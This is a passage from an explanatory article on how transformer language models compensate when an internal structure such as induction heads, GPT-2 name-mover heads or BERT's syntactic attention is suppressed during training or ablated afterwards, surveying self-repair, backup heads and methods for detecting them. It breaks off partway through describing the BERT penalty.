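# How neural networks compensate when training suppresses an internal structure

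## What it means for a network to compensate

A neural network's internal organization comes from training, in which an algorithm adjusts millions or billions of numerical weights until the network's outputs fit the training data. Researchers who inspect a trained network to work out how it functions sometimes find a recognizable structure, such as a neuron that responds to a single class of images, and want to know which of the network's capabilities depend on it. One way to investigate is to train a new network while suppressing the structure, by penalizing it, deleting the part that would carry it, or choosing an architecture or training data that keep it from forming. If a capability survives because training built or strengthened another mechanism for it, the network has compensated.

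Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, encountered compensation while trying to train language models that copy less. Language models are good at continuing a passage that appeared earlier in the same text. They usually do it with induction heads, small units that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what followed it. Şahin and colleagues scored how strongly a unit attends in this way, then penalized the induction pattern by adding the score, averaged over all such units, to the quantity that training minimizes. The score fell as intended, but the model still copied random sequences. When they examined its internals, they found that it now picked up the word from a position next to the usual one.

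The score and the copying accuracy alone left several possible explanations for the result. Copying might never have depended on induction heads, the same computation might have moved to units that the score did not detect, or a different computation might have taken over. The penalty might also have suppressed very little, as happened in an earlier version of the experiment, which computed the penalty on separate, artificial sequences. The model learned to avoid the pattern on those sequences but kept both the pattern and the copying on natural text. The score fell on both the artificial sequences and natural text only when Şahin and colleagues computed the penalty on the training text itself.

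### The parts of a transformer

Most of the relevant experiments use transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each position in the text. The vector at first represents only the token at that position. Each layer of the network then adds to it, and this running sum is called the residual stream. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes how two types of component, attention heads and blocks called MLPs, read from the stream and add their output back. Attention heads move information between positions, while MLPs process each position separately. After the last layer, the network converts the vector into a number called a logit for each token in its vocabulary, then uses the logits to compute a probability for each possible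 next token.

An attention head at position i assigns a positive weight A(i, j) to every position j up to and including i, and the weights sum to one. To set them, the head compares a query, computed from the vector at i, with a key computed from the vector at each j. It also computes a value from the vector at each j and adds the weighted average of these values to position i. So a head selects which positions to read and, separably, determines what to carry over from them. Compensation is possible in large part because all components write to one shared sum. A later head can use what an earlier head wrote, and deleting one contribution leaves the others in place.

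Training lowers the loss, which for a language model is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Researchers save copies of the network, called checkpoints, during training. They may also repeat the run with another seed, the number that fixes its random choices, to see how much the outcome varies by chance.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) examined checkpoints from 34 transformers during training. In those with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly, in the larger models between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. In the same window, the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. This coincidence held across model sizes and two datasets, and it made induction heads look important. But Olsson and colleagues noted a possible confound.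 The networks might have been learning to combine their layers in general, which would produce induction heads and other useful structures at the same time. Observing training more closely does not settle which explanation is right, but intervening in it might.

### How an induction head works

In the sequence "red cup nine sea red cup nine", with positions numbered 1 to 7, the token "red" appears again at position 5, and the correct next token is "cup". The induction circuit predicts this in three steps.

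1. In an early layer, a previous-token head at position 2 attends to position 1 and adds a record of "red" to the running sum. Position 2 now holds "cup" together with the information that "red" came just before.
2. In a later layer, the induction head at position 5 forms a query from "red". The keys it compares this with come from the records of preceding tokens, so the best match is position 2.
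3. The same head copies "cup" from position 2 to the output, raising the logit of "cup".

The circuit works the same way for any tokens, so researchers test for it with random ones, which rule out memorized phrases. It requires two layers of attention because a single head computes its weights from the contents of the two positions it compares, and without the earlier head's record, the vector at position 2 contains no information about "red".

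*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) divides the process into smaller steps: attending to the previous token, copying it forward, reading queries, keys and values from the right parts of the running sum, matching, and copying to the output. This helps because an intervention can affect one step and leave the others alone. The penalty in the opening example acted on where the head attends and put no direct pressure on the copying.

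The measure behind that penalty is the prefix-matching score. Feed the network s random tokens, followed by the same tokens again without the last one. For a head h,

score(h) = [A(s+1, 2) + A(s+2, 3) + … + A(2s−1, s)] / (s−1)

This is the head's average attention weight from each repeated token to the token that followed its earlier occurrence. In the example, s is 4, and the relevant weights are A(5, 2), A(6, 3) and A(7, 4). If they were 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the head's score would be 0.8.

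Olsson and colleagues require an induction head to attend to the right token and to raise that token's logit through its output. The prefix-matching score measures only the first property, and a head can score high on it but low on copying, which is the second. In a model with 13 billion parameters, they found a head that copies text literally and scored 0.75 on prefix matching and 0.89 on copying. Another head, which helps with translation, scored 0.85 on prefix matching but only 0.20 on copying.

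The opening example shows the opposite gap, with low scores but intact copying, and the short sequence suggests how this could arise. Position 3 holds "nine", but a previous-token head also leaves a record of "cup" there. A head that attends from position 5 to position 3 could get "cup" from that record, and this would not raise the score because the formula does not include A(5, 3). Position 1 could not provide "cup" because it comes before that word and these models read only backward. Şahin and colleagues report the shifted attention pattern but do not trace the rest of the circuit, so this account of the new route is likely but not established.

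### Two different questions

Researchers can study a structure with less compute by leaving training alone and intervening on the finished network. In an ablation, they replace a component's output with zero, with its average over many inputs, or with its value on some other input, and see what changes. Makou and colleagues note that the choice of replacement can materially change the result. The result can also depend on whether researchers remove the component or restore it. Removing it from a working run tests whether the network needs it there, while restoring it in a run that otherwise lacks the relevant information tests whether it is sufficient.

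Ablating part of a trained network leaves the weights as they were, so it shows whether the network now uses that part. To test whether the network could have learned the capability without it, researchers can suppress the part during training, which lets all the other weights adapt to its absence.

Singh and colleagues studied both questions in the same small transformer, which had two layers of eight attention heads each and no MLPs. It received two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then a third image from the same class as one of the two. It had to output the matching label. The labels changed at random from sequence to sequence, so the network had to use the examples in the sequence rather than memorized pairs. It reached 99.99% accuracy, and all eight heads in the second layer showed some induction behavior, which was strongest in Head 3.

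Ablating Head 3 lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, and ablating any one of the other seven heads made almost no difference. But when Singh and colleagues switched off all the second-layer heads except Head 3, accuracy was still about 98%, and several other heads also did well alone. The remaining heads compensated when one was removed, so ablating heads one at a time did not show how much each could contribute.

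Singh and colleagues then retrained the network eight times from the same starting weights, each time with only one of the eight second-layer heads active throughout. Every version learned the task to near-perfect training accuracy, though more slowly than the full network. Head 1 was the second strongest head in the original network and the second to emerge, yet it was the third slowest of the eight to learn alone. A part's role in a trained network is therefore a poor guide to what it could have learned. The exact ranking is weak evidence, because the task is a toy one and all eight runs share a starting point.

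Ablation can also mislead in the other direction. Later layers adapt to a component during training, so removing it afterward may push their inputs outside the range they normally handle. Olsson and colleagues give the example of a head with no meaningful role whose ablation shifts the inputs to an MLP and so breaks its neurons. A network might therefore compensate easily for a component's absence during training even if ablating it afterward has a large effect. A small effect may reflect self-repair, in which later components offset the damage within a single forward pass, without any change in the weights, as the backup heads in GPT-2 do. A structure may also matter only while the network is learning a capability. Ablating it after training would then be harmless, but suppressing it from the start would not. Syntactic attention in the language model BERT is one candidate for such a structure.

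It might seem that ablating every checkpoint would close the gap between the two methods. Singh and colleagues show why it does not, using a model with just three vectors, a, b and c, trained to reproduce a target product:

L = ½ Σ (a*ᵢ b*ⱼ c*ₖ − aᵢ bⱼ cₖ)²

The starred letters are the correct values, and the sum runs over all i, j and k. The gradient for a is proportional to the entries of b and c, so a hardly changes while those are small. Likewise, b and c each hardly change while the other two are small, so the loss stays on a plateau and then drops suddenly. If we insert the correct b and c into each checkpoint from this run, the quality of a still appears to jump. But if b and c have their correct values from the start of training, a improves smoothly. Studying compensation requires knowing how a would have developed if b and c had not slowed its learning, but the checkpoints only show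 how it developed when they did.

### What can happen after suppression

Even when suppression really works, a capability may survive because it never relied on the suppressed structure, so nothing had to replace it. In their main experiment, Şahin and colleagues removed the training reward for copying instead of penalizing an attention pattern. Accuracy at repeating random sequences fell by 66% relative to an ordinary model. But on 34 tasks that call for an answer from outside the prompt, such as naming Egypt's capital after seeing a few other countries and their capitals, average accuracy fell only from 20.6% to 19.5%. The heads that earlier work had linked to such tasks also formed in the suppressed model and still mattered there. The natural explanation is that these tasks never depended on the suppressed structure, but successful compensation would look the same from the outside. Telling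 the two apart requires knowing whether the ordinary model used the structure for those tasks.

In relocation, the same mechanism forms in different components. For example, Singh and colleagues trained a transformer with only Head 1 active. Head 3, which could nearly solve the task alone in the original network, was off from the start, and Head 1 learned to solve it instead. The computation is almost certainly the same, since with random labels the obvious solution is to match the image and copy its label.

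An alternative mechanism reaches the same result by a different computation. Olsson and colleagues found evidence of one for induction in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, in heads that work by "pointer arithmetic". In the example sequence, an earlier head at position 5 would attend to the first "red" and copy its position, 1. The later head would add one and attend to position 2, which holds "cup", without any record of which token came before "cup". This is not compensation, because nobody had suppressed anything in GPT-2, but it shows that there is a second mechanism for training to find. The prefix-matching score can't distinguish the two mechanisms. It would be high for both, because both end up attending to the same token.

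The copying model from the opening is a borderline case between relocation and an alternative mechanism. It still seems to match and copy, but if it reads from position 3, it has to match on the token two places back instead of one, which is a slightly different computation.

Compensation can also be partial, with the capability returning weaker, later or only for some inputs. For example, Singh and colleagues forced first-layer heads to attend only to the previous token. This changed little when applied to some of the heads, but severely slowed learning when applied to all of them. They suspect that some first-layer heads normally help the second layer learn to copy labels, and that constraining every first-layer head removed that help. Whether the capability counts as kept or lost in such cases depends on how long the network is trained.

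Finally, the loss may be real. Transformers with one layer cannot form ordinary induction heads, and the ones that Olsson and colleagues trained never gained much ability to use earlier text. That alone is weak evidence, because one-layer networks differ from deeper ones in many ways. So Olsson and colleagues made a small change to the architecture that supplies what the missing layer would have provided. They let each head blend the key at a position with the key at the position before it:

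new kⱼ = σ(α) kⱼ + (1 − σ(α)) kⱼ₋₁

Here σ(α) is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns. The key at "cup" can now carry information about "red" without help from an earlier head. With this change, one-layer models did develop the ability, and two-layer models developed it sooner. Restoring one ingredient brought the capability back, which makes it much more plausible that the ingredient's absence had caused the loss.

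### Redundancy and degeneracy

Biologists distinguish two reasons why a system can keep working after damage, redundancy and degeneracy. *Networked buffering*, a paper on robustness in complex systems, defines redundancy as the coexistence of identical components with identical functions. Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally set out the term degeneracy in 2001. *Network, degeneracy and bow tie*, a paper on the immune system, defines it as the capacity of parts that are built differently to do the same job. In the paper's example of a boat, twin engines are redundant, while sails and oars are degenerate.

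The induction heads in Singh and colleagues' network are close to redundant, although they differ in strength. So are its three previous-token heads, each of which could support at least one of the strongest induction heads without the other two. Ordinary induction and pointer arithmetic are degenerate, since they are different mechanisms that do the same job. Redundancy and degeneracy describe what a system contains, whereas compensation happens during training. But the outcomes of compensation differ in a similar way. Relocation leaves a network with the usual kind of part in an unusual place, while an alternative mechanism gives it a different kind of part that does the same job.

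A network that has switched to an alternative mechanism may match an ordinary one on the usual test but do worse on other inputs. *Networked buffering* notes that degenerate parts respond alike only under some conditions. For instance, pointer arithmetic works only if the running sum contains information about positions, and the models that Olsson and colleagues trained do not put any there.

Different wiring alone does not establish degeneracy of this sort. Makou and colleagues searched five language models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, for the connections responsible for copying a sequence. They ran 75 searches, varying only how common the tokens were. Rare and common tokens gave different sets of connections, but so did repeated searches within the same frequency band. Connections found with one group of tokens generally worked for the others, and in the four larger models,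 the connections shared across most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The method can detect real differences, as it did in small transformers that Makou and colleagues had trained to follow two rules using separate components. A suppressed network with unfamiliar wiring may therefore still be carrying out the familiar computation, and researchers need to check what the new connections compute before calling them an alternative mechanism.

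## Backup attention heads and repair without further training

The best-studied case of self-repair comes from GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model predicts "Mary". This task is called indirect object identification. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced the prediction to particular heads, using prompts generated from 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. They measured the margin, which is the logit of the correct name minus that of the other name. Over 100,000 prompts, the margin averaged 3.56, and the model preferred the correct name 99.3% of the time.

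A model can solve the task by finding the names, discarding the one that appears twice, and outputting the remaining one. The heads do this in roughly three stages.

1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and record where it was. Some induction heads add to this record. Here their output marks a repeated name and its position, instead of predicting the next word.
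2. At the last word of the prompt, S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) read the record and change the queries of the heads in the next stage, which then attend less to "John".
3. Name-mover heads, also at the last word, attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

The three main name-movers are heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, where the first number gives the layer and the second the head, both counted from zero. Two more heads, 10.7 and 11.10, instead lower the logit of whichever name they attend to. Wang and colleagues called these negative name-movers and guessed that they limit the loss when the model is wrong.

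To test the name-movers, Wang and colleagues replaced the name-movers' outputs with averages over sentences built from the same template but containing three unrelated names, which kept the grammar but removed the information about which name to choose. With all three name-movers replaced, the margin fell by only 5% instead of collapsing. When they searched again for heads that wrote directly to the output, they found that several heads with little influence before were now promoting "Mary". They picked the eight strongest that had no other role in the circuit and named them backup name-movers. Both negative name-movers also pushed less against the correct name, and one of them, 10.7, now promoted it.

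Of the eight backup heads, four attend and copy much as the name-movers do, two attend equally to both names and copy both, and two attend mainly to "John". Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their cutoff for including a head was arbitrary, so the number eight has no special meaning.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, later measured the same circuit more closely. In their runs the margin started at 2.57, and removing the three name-movers lowered it by 0.28, or about 11%. Removing the name-movers and the eight backups together had 1.9 times the summed effect of removing each group alone. Redundancy should produce this pattern, because each group compensates for the loss of the other, so removing only one understates what they contribute together.

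Gong and colleagues also measured the backups' own contribution to the margin, which rose from 0.57 to 1.68 when the name-movers were removed. They then removed the name-movers again while holding the backups at their original outputs, and the margin fell by a further 0.57. The backups therefore do part of the repair. But their contribution had risen by 1.11, about twice this further loss, so something else probably makes up part of the difference when the backups are held fixed.

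### A model trained without dropout

Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout had caused this self-repair. Dropout sets a random part of the network's internal values to zero at each training step, which trains the network not to rely on any single part. If dropout were the whole explanation, self-repair would occur only in models trained with it.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family that was trained without any form of dropout. They gave it 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they ablated the attention and MLP layers one at a time, replacing that layer's output at the last position with its output on other prompts from the same dataset.

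Researchers compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's preferred token, with everything else held fixed. The total effect is the change in that logit when researchers ablate the layer and let all later layers respond. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, since ablating a layer also disturbs whatever depends on it.

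The later layers accounted for the gap in two ways. First, some attention layers contributed more when an earlier one was removed. For example, attention layer 20 contributed more after McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. Second, late MLP layers suppressed the preferred token less. In the intact model they lower that token's logit, which McGrath and colleagues call erasure, but they lowered it less when an attention layer that promoted the token was missing. Suppose an attention layer adds 1 to a logit and a later MLP responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the attention layer also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1, even though no other part has taken over the attention layer's function.

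In the middle layers, where repair was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The size of a layer's direct effect best predicted the size of the response at layer 23 of 32, where it explained 92% of the variance. Almost all of the response at that depth came from MLPs suppressing the logit less. Other attention layers contributed more than MLPs only at shallower layers.

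So dropout isn't necessary for self-repair, though it may have strengthened the effect in GPT-2. Evidence from a single model in another family can't rule that out. McGrath and colleagues found self-repair puzzling because a model in ordinary use never loses a layer, so the capacity to cope with such a loss seems to waste parameters. They conjectured that training might occasionally break components and that this "natural dropout" would reward robustness, but they did not test the idea.

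### How much repair there is on ordinary text

Factual prompts and sentences about Mary and John are narrow tests, and a whole layer is a large thing to remove. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, therefore ablated single heads on ordinary text, in models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama families. For Pythia-1B they used a million tokens from the dataset on which it was trained. They defined

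self-repair = (change in the correct token's logit) − (change in the head's direct effect)

If a head contributes 0.5 to the correct logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Because most heads matter for few tokens, the analysis focused on the 2% of tokens where each head's direct effect was largest.

Rushing and Nanda found some repair for many heads in later layers, in every model they tried. Repair was incomplete on average, so ablating a head usually still did some harm, but the amount varied widely. For the same head, repair could be close to zero on one token and larger than the head's whole contribution on another, so that the model did better without the head. For some heads with large direct effects, those effects had no clear relation to the damage from ablation. Rushing and Nanda concluded that no single simple mechanism was likely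 to explain self-repair.

One contribution came from an unexpected place. Before a transformer computes its logits, it divides the final residual stream by a number S that is proportional to the stream's length, a step called LayerNorm. (Llama models use a close variant.) Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the divisor drops to a smaller S′ and every remaining contribution grows. If nothing else responds, the correct logit changes by

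Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

where ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. Take a logit of 10, a head that contributed 0.5, and a ratio S/S′ of 1.02. The first term adds 0.2 and the second subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31. Nearly two fifths of the loss has disappeared although no head or neuron did anything different.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, across many layers and models. The figure is rough. Some raw percentages were extreme, so they limited each one to between 0 and 100 before averaging, and they note that the same 30% could arise if normalization overcorrected in three cases out of ten. The results also depend on the ablation method. For one head in Pythia-160M, the divisor shrank on 91% of the selected tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output on other text,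 and on all of them when they replaced it with zero. Some published self-repair may therefore be due more to the ablation method than to the model.

They also examined individual neurons in the MLP layers whose effect weakens. In Llama-7B, the most responsive of the 11,008 neurons in the last layer compensated for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in more than 40% of cases. But the most responsive neurons varied from prompt to prompt. When they ablated a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most responsive on more than 16% of the tokens tested.

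The backup heads in GPT-2 may simply be name-movers that come later in the network, with no special role as reserves. On ordinary text, some of them move names even without any ablation. Rushing and Nanda also report that they start copying names in the indirect-object task if they receive the residual stream that the name-movers normally read. Perhaps several heads can do this job, and the earliest one to do it also writes a signal that keeps later ones from repeating it. Removing the early head would then remove the signal too, allowing later heads to copy the name.

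Rushing and Nanda observed informally that previous-token heads and induction heads did not seem to be repaired. But in the small network that Singh and colleagues studied, the other induction heads compensated almost completely for the loss of the strongest one. Spare capacity for induction probably depends on the model and the task.

### Why a backup is hard to find in an intact model

Wang and colleagues found the backups because they had already removed the name-movers. A researcher who ablates heads one at a time in an intact model could easily miss them, and Gong and colleagues prove that in an extreme case no amount of care would help. Let q be 1 when the name-movers are present and 0 when they are gone, and let b be the activity of a backup head, which is 1 unless someone ablates it. Suppose the contribution to the correct logit is

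q + (1 − q) × b

Add a useless head, n, that has the same activity as b but does not appear in the formula. Ablating each of them gives these contributions:

| | No other ablation | Backup b ablated | Useless head n ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name-movers present | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Name-movers removed | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The top row, where the name-movers are present, is the same throughout, so only the bottom row distinguishes a perfect backup from a head that does nothing. Methods that use gradients to estimate the effect of an ablation can't distinguish them either when the name-movers are present, because the derivative with respect to b is 1 − q, which is then zero.

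Their method, conditional co-ablation, measures both rows. The researcher supplies a set S of components to remove, here the three name-movers, and the method gives every other head u the score

score(u) = E(effect of ablating u after removing S) − E(effect of ablating u with S in place)

The function E turns a change in the logits into a single number. If v is the list of changes, one per token in the vocabulary, and p is the intact model's probability for each token, then

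E(v) = average over prompts of Σ pᵢ (vᵢ − v̄)²

with v̄ the probability-weighted mean change. This is a variance, and it ignores any shift that raises all logits equally, since such a shift leaves the predictions unchanged. A head that matters equally in both states scores zero, however important it is. A high score means that the head became more important when S disappeared.

Gong and colleagues ranked the other 141 heads in GPT-2 small by this score and calculated the chance that a randomly chosen head from the eight known backups outranks a randomly chosen other head. Random ranking would give 0.5. Conditional co-ablation reached 0.941, against 0.665 for the best method that uses only the intact model. Measuring each head only after removing the name-movers gave 0.758, because heads that were already important before the removal also ranked high. A gradient-based method rose to 0.938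 when Gong and colleagues used it to compare the model with and without the name-movers, so the comparison matters more than how the effect is measured.

Gong and colleagues tested whether any serious damage would bring out the same heads. They drew 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name-movers in depth, in harm to the task and in how far they shifted the model's output. Removing these sets instead gave an average score of 0.40, with a standard deviation of 0.13, which is no better than guessing. Normalization does not explain the result either, because with the divisor fixed at its original values, the backups kept about 80% of their growth and the score rose to 0.983.

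The 0.941 figure is somewhat circular. Wang and colleagues had identified the backups by removing the same three heads and looking for others whose influence grew, so a method that repeats this procedure has an advantage. In a better test that didn't use those labels, Gong and colleagues removed the name-movers and held the eight top-scoring heads at their original outputs, which eliminated 0.90 of the margin. Doing the same with eight random heads eliminated 0.27, with wide variation.

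The evidence is weaker beyond this circuit. Twelve further tests compared the scores with directly measured repair, covering name-movers, S-inhibition heads, induction heads and duplicate-token heads. Agreement was positive in 11 of the 12 but averaged only 0.12, where 1 is a perfect match. The method can locate the backups of a well-understood circuit, but it is currently a weak guide to repair in general.

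### Does anything take over?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that later components in the intact model already oppose an earlier component's signal, in proportion to its strength. In their account, when ablation removes that signal, the opposition fades and researchers record the change as a repair. They reject the idea, suggested by words like "backup" and "dormant", that the later components wait until another one fails.

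An ordinary ablation compares only two states, so it cannot distinguish a switch from a gradual response. Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal continuously. They asked four instruction-tuned models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, whether statements were true or false, and paired each statement with one of the opposite kind that differed only in the fact it asserted. In every model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the verdict. They called these the core and set each core neuron's activation to

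a(λ) = m − (λ/2) × Δ

where m is the midpoint between its activations on the two statements and Δ is the second activation minus the first. The dose λ is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the neuron no longer distinguishes the statements, and −1 when it has the value that belongs to the opposite statement.

At each dose they measured how much a later unit r contributed to the verdict. They did so by giving the unit the activation it would have on the paired statement and seeing how much of the correct answer's lead disappeared. Their claim is that this contribution follows an affine law, meaning a straight line:

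E(λ) = own + γλ

The constant "own" is what the unit contributes when the core carries no signal, and it can differ between true and false statements. The slope γ measures how strongly the unit's contribution depends on the core. A unit with negative γ is a counterweight, which contributes more as the core's signal weakens, while a unit with positive γ is a relay, which passes the signal on.

One neuron in Gemma-2-9B shows how this could be mistaken for a rescue. For true statements, its fitted values are own = −0.33 and γ = −0.73, so in the intact model it contributes −0.33 − 0.73 = −1.06, which works against the correct verdict. It contributes −0.33 at a dose of 0 and +0.40 at a dose of −1. Someone who ablated the core and looked only at the change would see this neuron's contribution rise by 0.73 and might well call it a backup.

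Ahmad and colleagues fitted such lines to 81 units downstream of the core. They call these units directions because each writes along a fixed direction in the residual stream. They counted 68 as following the law, 52 of them counterweights and 16 relays. Slopes were larger for units whose weights aligned better with what the core writes (rank correlation 0.73). This supports the idea that the coupling is a fixed property of the network, which ablation only reveals. Normalization accounted for at most 4.5% of the responses they checked, far below Rushing and Nanda's 30%. One likely reason is that deleting a head usually shortens the residual stream, whereas replacing a signal with its opposite may not.

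They then applied the method to the indirect-object circuit, with name-movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core. Ten of the heads they examined are in later layers, where the intervention can affect them. Seven of these followed the law. All seven were counterweights, and four are among the eight backups. The strongest was 10.7, the negative name-mover whose effect had reversed in the original experiment. Its slope was −0.89, seven times the next largest.

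The law has narrower support than the paper's title suggests. The responses level off outside the range from −1 to 1, where a straight line no longer fits. Within that range, the lines predicted responses at doses that Ahmad and colleagues had held back, capturing between 65% and 91% of the variance depending on the model, but a slightly curved line predicted them better. In the main experiment, Ahmad and colleagues counted a unit as following the law if its slope was reliably different from zero, which is stronger evidence that the unit depends on the core than that the relationship is linear. That experiment included only units chosen because their outputs promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood, and it covered a single task, with the answer read at a single word.

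The result for the backup heads is also less clear. Heads 10.1 and 10.6 are two of the four that Wang and colleagues thought most similar to name-movers, yet their slopes were too small to distinguish from zero. This may be because the third name-mover, 10.0, was still working, so there was less to replace. When the reference point was set another way, all ten heads followed the law, but the lines predicted held-back doses less well.

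The disagreement is smaller than it first appears. If q in the formula q + (1 − q) × b falls gradually from 1 to 0 instead of switching, the backup's contribution is 1 − q, which is also a straight line with a negative slope. A perfectly dormant backup is therefore one kind of counterweight, and a straight line alone isn't enough to distinguish the two accounts. They differ in the contribution in the intact model, which is zero for a dormant backup and negative for a component that was holding the answer back. The eight backups in GPT-2 fit neither description well. In Gong and colleagues' measurements, they together added 0.57 to the margin before anyone removed the name-movers, and more afterward.

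Both kinds of response seem to occur. Head 10.7 and the erasing MLPs fit the account of Ahmad and colleagues, since much of their response to an ablation is to stop subtracting. The backups that copy "Mary" more strongly after an ablation are doing more of the name-movers' job, and it seems fair to call that taking over even if the change is gradual. The distinction matters for compensation because training can use a head as another route to the capability only if that head can do the job itself.

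### A circuit with no backup

Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, looked for a backup and did not find one. They had GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B continue sentences such as "The bridge was inspected by the", which should be followed by a person, and "The bridge was flooded by the", which should be followed by a thing or an event. In each model they ranked the connections between components by estimated importance, then took the smallest top-ranked set that recovered at least 85% of the difference between the two kinds of sentence. This set contained 1.7% of all connections in Qwen and between 7% and 13% in the others.

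Punzo and colleagues found that cutting the 20 highest-ranked connections left less than 6% of the behavior in every model, while cutting any other group of 20 they tried left at least 58%. They then removed the whole circuit and repeated the search on what remained. The best circuit they found recovered less than 0.05% of the behavior. When they removed only the top 20 connections and searched again, the best circuit recovered less than 6%.

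This rules out a compact backup that the same search could detect. Punzo and colleagues point out that there could still be a capacity spread thinly over many connections, or one that would appear with different sentences or a different measure.

The location of the damage may explain much of the contrast with the name-movers. One of the most important connections in the animacy circuit leads from the input to the first MLP layer, which prepares information about the verb for the rest of the network. Without this connection, later components receive little of the information they would need to compensate. Wang and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2, which still did the indirect-object task well after they ablated any single MLP layer except the first. The name-movers act near the end of the process, so when they are removed, the record of the repeated name is still in the residual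 stream and several later heads can read it.

### From a removed part to one that never forms

If someone retrained GPT-2 small and kept heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 from ever moving names, one or more other heads in the same layers would probably become the new name-movers, which would be relocation. The backups are evidence that these other heads can learn to copy names, and training on ordinary text would still reward the network for doing so. Relocation would be even more likely if the suppression started late and training then continued, because the backups would already exist and training could strengthen them.

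But the backups developed in a network that had name-movers. The S-inhibition heads formed in the same training run and were useful partly because they affected the name-movers' attention. Without name-movers, the S-inhibition heads might not have formed, or might have formed too late for other heads to use. The network might have learned the same algorithm in different heads, found another way to choose between the names, or learned the task late and badly. Ablating the name-movers after training can't show which would have happened, because the network keeps everything it learned while they were working.

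Some kinds of self-repair would have no counterpart in a network trained with the structure suppressed. A neuron that learned to oppose a particular head may do so less after that head is ablated, but this does not reveal another route to the capability, because the neuron would have had nothing to oppose if the head had never formed. Normalization only rescales what the network has already computed in a single run, so its boost would not help a network learn to compute something new. A model could score well on self-repair for both reasons and still fail to learn the capability if researchers suppressed the structure from the start.

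The lack of a backup in a finished model also doesn't show that a network would fail to compensate if the structure were suppressed during training. The animacy circuit has no detectable backup in the finished models, but a network that lacked the usual connections from the beginning could have learned to pass information about the verb through other connections. In Singh and colleagues' small network, even heads that normally contributed almost nothing learned the task when trained alone. Once a suppressed model has been trained, conditional co-ablation could help to find which components support a capability in it.

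## Suppressing syntactic attention in BERT

BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, learns by predicting the 15% of tokens that training hides in a passage. It uses the words on both sides of each hidden token, so its attention heads can attend to words before and after a given position. Some heads learn to track grammatical relations between words. In an example from Naomi Saphra's *The Parable of the Prinia’s Egg*, the model has to fill in the verb "builds". A head that specializes in subjects puts its highest weight on "bird", and one that specializes in objects puts its highest weight on "nests".

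In *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), Chen, Shwartz-Ziv, Saphra and colleagues tested whether BERT needs such heads to learn grammar. They called the heads' specialization syntactic attention structure and trained BERT from scratch with a penalty on it. The suppressed model was nearly as good as an ordinary one on a broad set of language tasks, but clearly worse at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

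### Grammar in the attention, then in the predictions

A dependency parse links each word in a sentence to a parent, the word it modifies or depends on. In "birds build ugly nests", the parent of "ugly" is "nests", and the parent of both "birds" and "nests" is "build". Chen and colleagues used these links to score a model's attention in three steps.

1. For each word, every head "guesses" a parent, namely the other word with the highest attention weight to or from it.
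2. For each type of link, such as subject or object, they keep the head whose guesses are most often right.
3. The score is the share of words whose parent the chosen head identifies correctly.

This is the unlabeled attachment score. Chen and colleagues computed it on 1,000 Wall Street Journal articles with known parses.

They measured grammatical ability separately, with a benchmark called BLiMP. It has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, and the two sentences in a pair differ in one grammatical point, as in "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". To score a sentence x, they hid each token in turn and added up the log probabilities that the model gave to the hidden tokens:

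score(x) = Σ log P(xᵢ | all the other tokens in x)

The model is right if the grammatical sentence scores higher, so guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5.

In three ordinary runs with different seeds, the loss fell steeply over a stretch of 20,000 to 30,000 training steps. The attachment score shot up at the beginning of this stretch and then leveled off. The loss kept falling, and only then did BLiMP accuracy start its own steep climb. To date these changes, Chen and colleagues looked for the step t at which a curve f bends upward most sharply, which is where

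[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

is largest. They call this point the structure onset for the attachment score and the capabilities onset for BLiMP. Both remained abrupt when they replaced the all-or-nothing measures with continuous ones, such as the average attention weight on the correct word.

The order suggests that grammatical ability depends on syntactic attention. But as with the timing of induction heads, a broader change in the network could have caused both.

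### What the penalty acts on

For two linked words i and j, let A(i, j) be the attention weight from i to j in some head. Chen and colleagues defined

γ(i, j) = max A(i, j) + max A(j, i)

with each maximum taken over all heads in all layers. They then trained on

L = masked-word loss + λ Σ γ(i, j)

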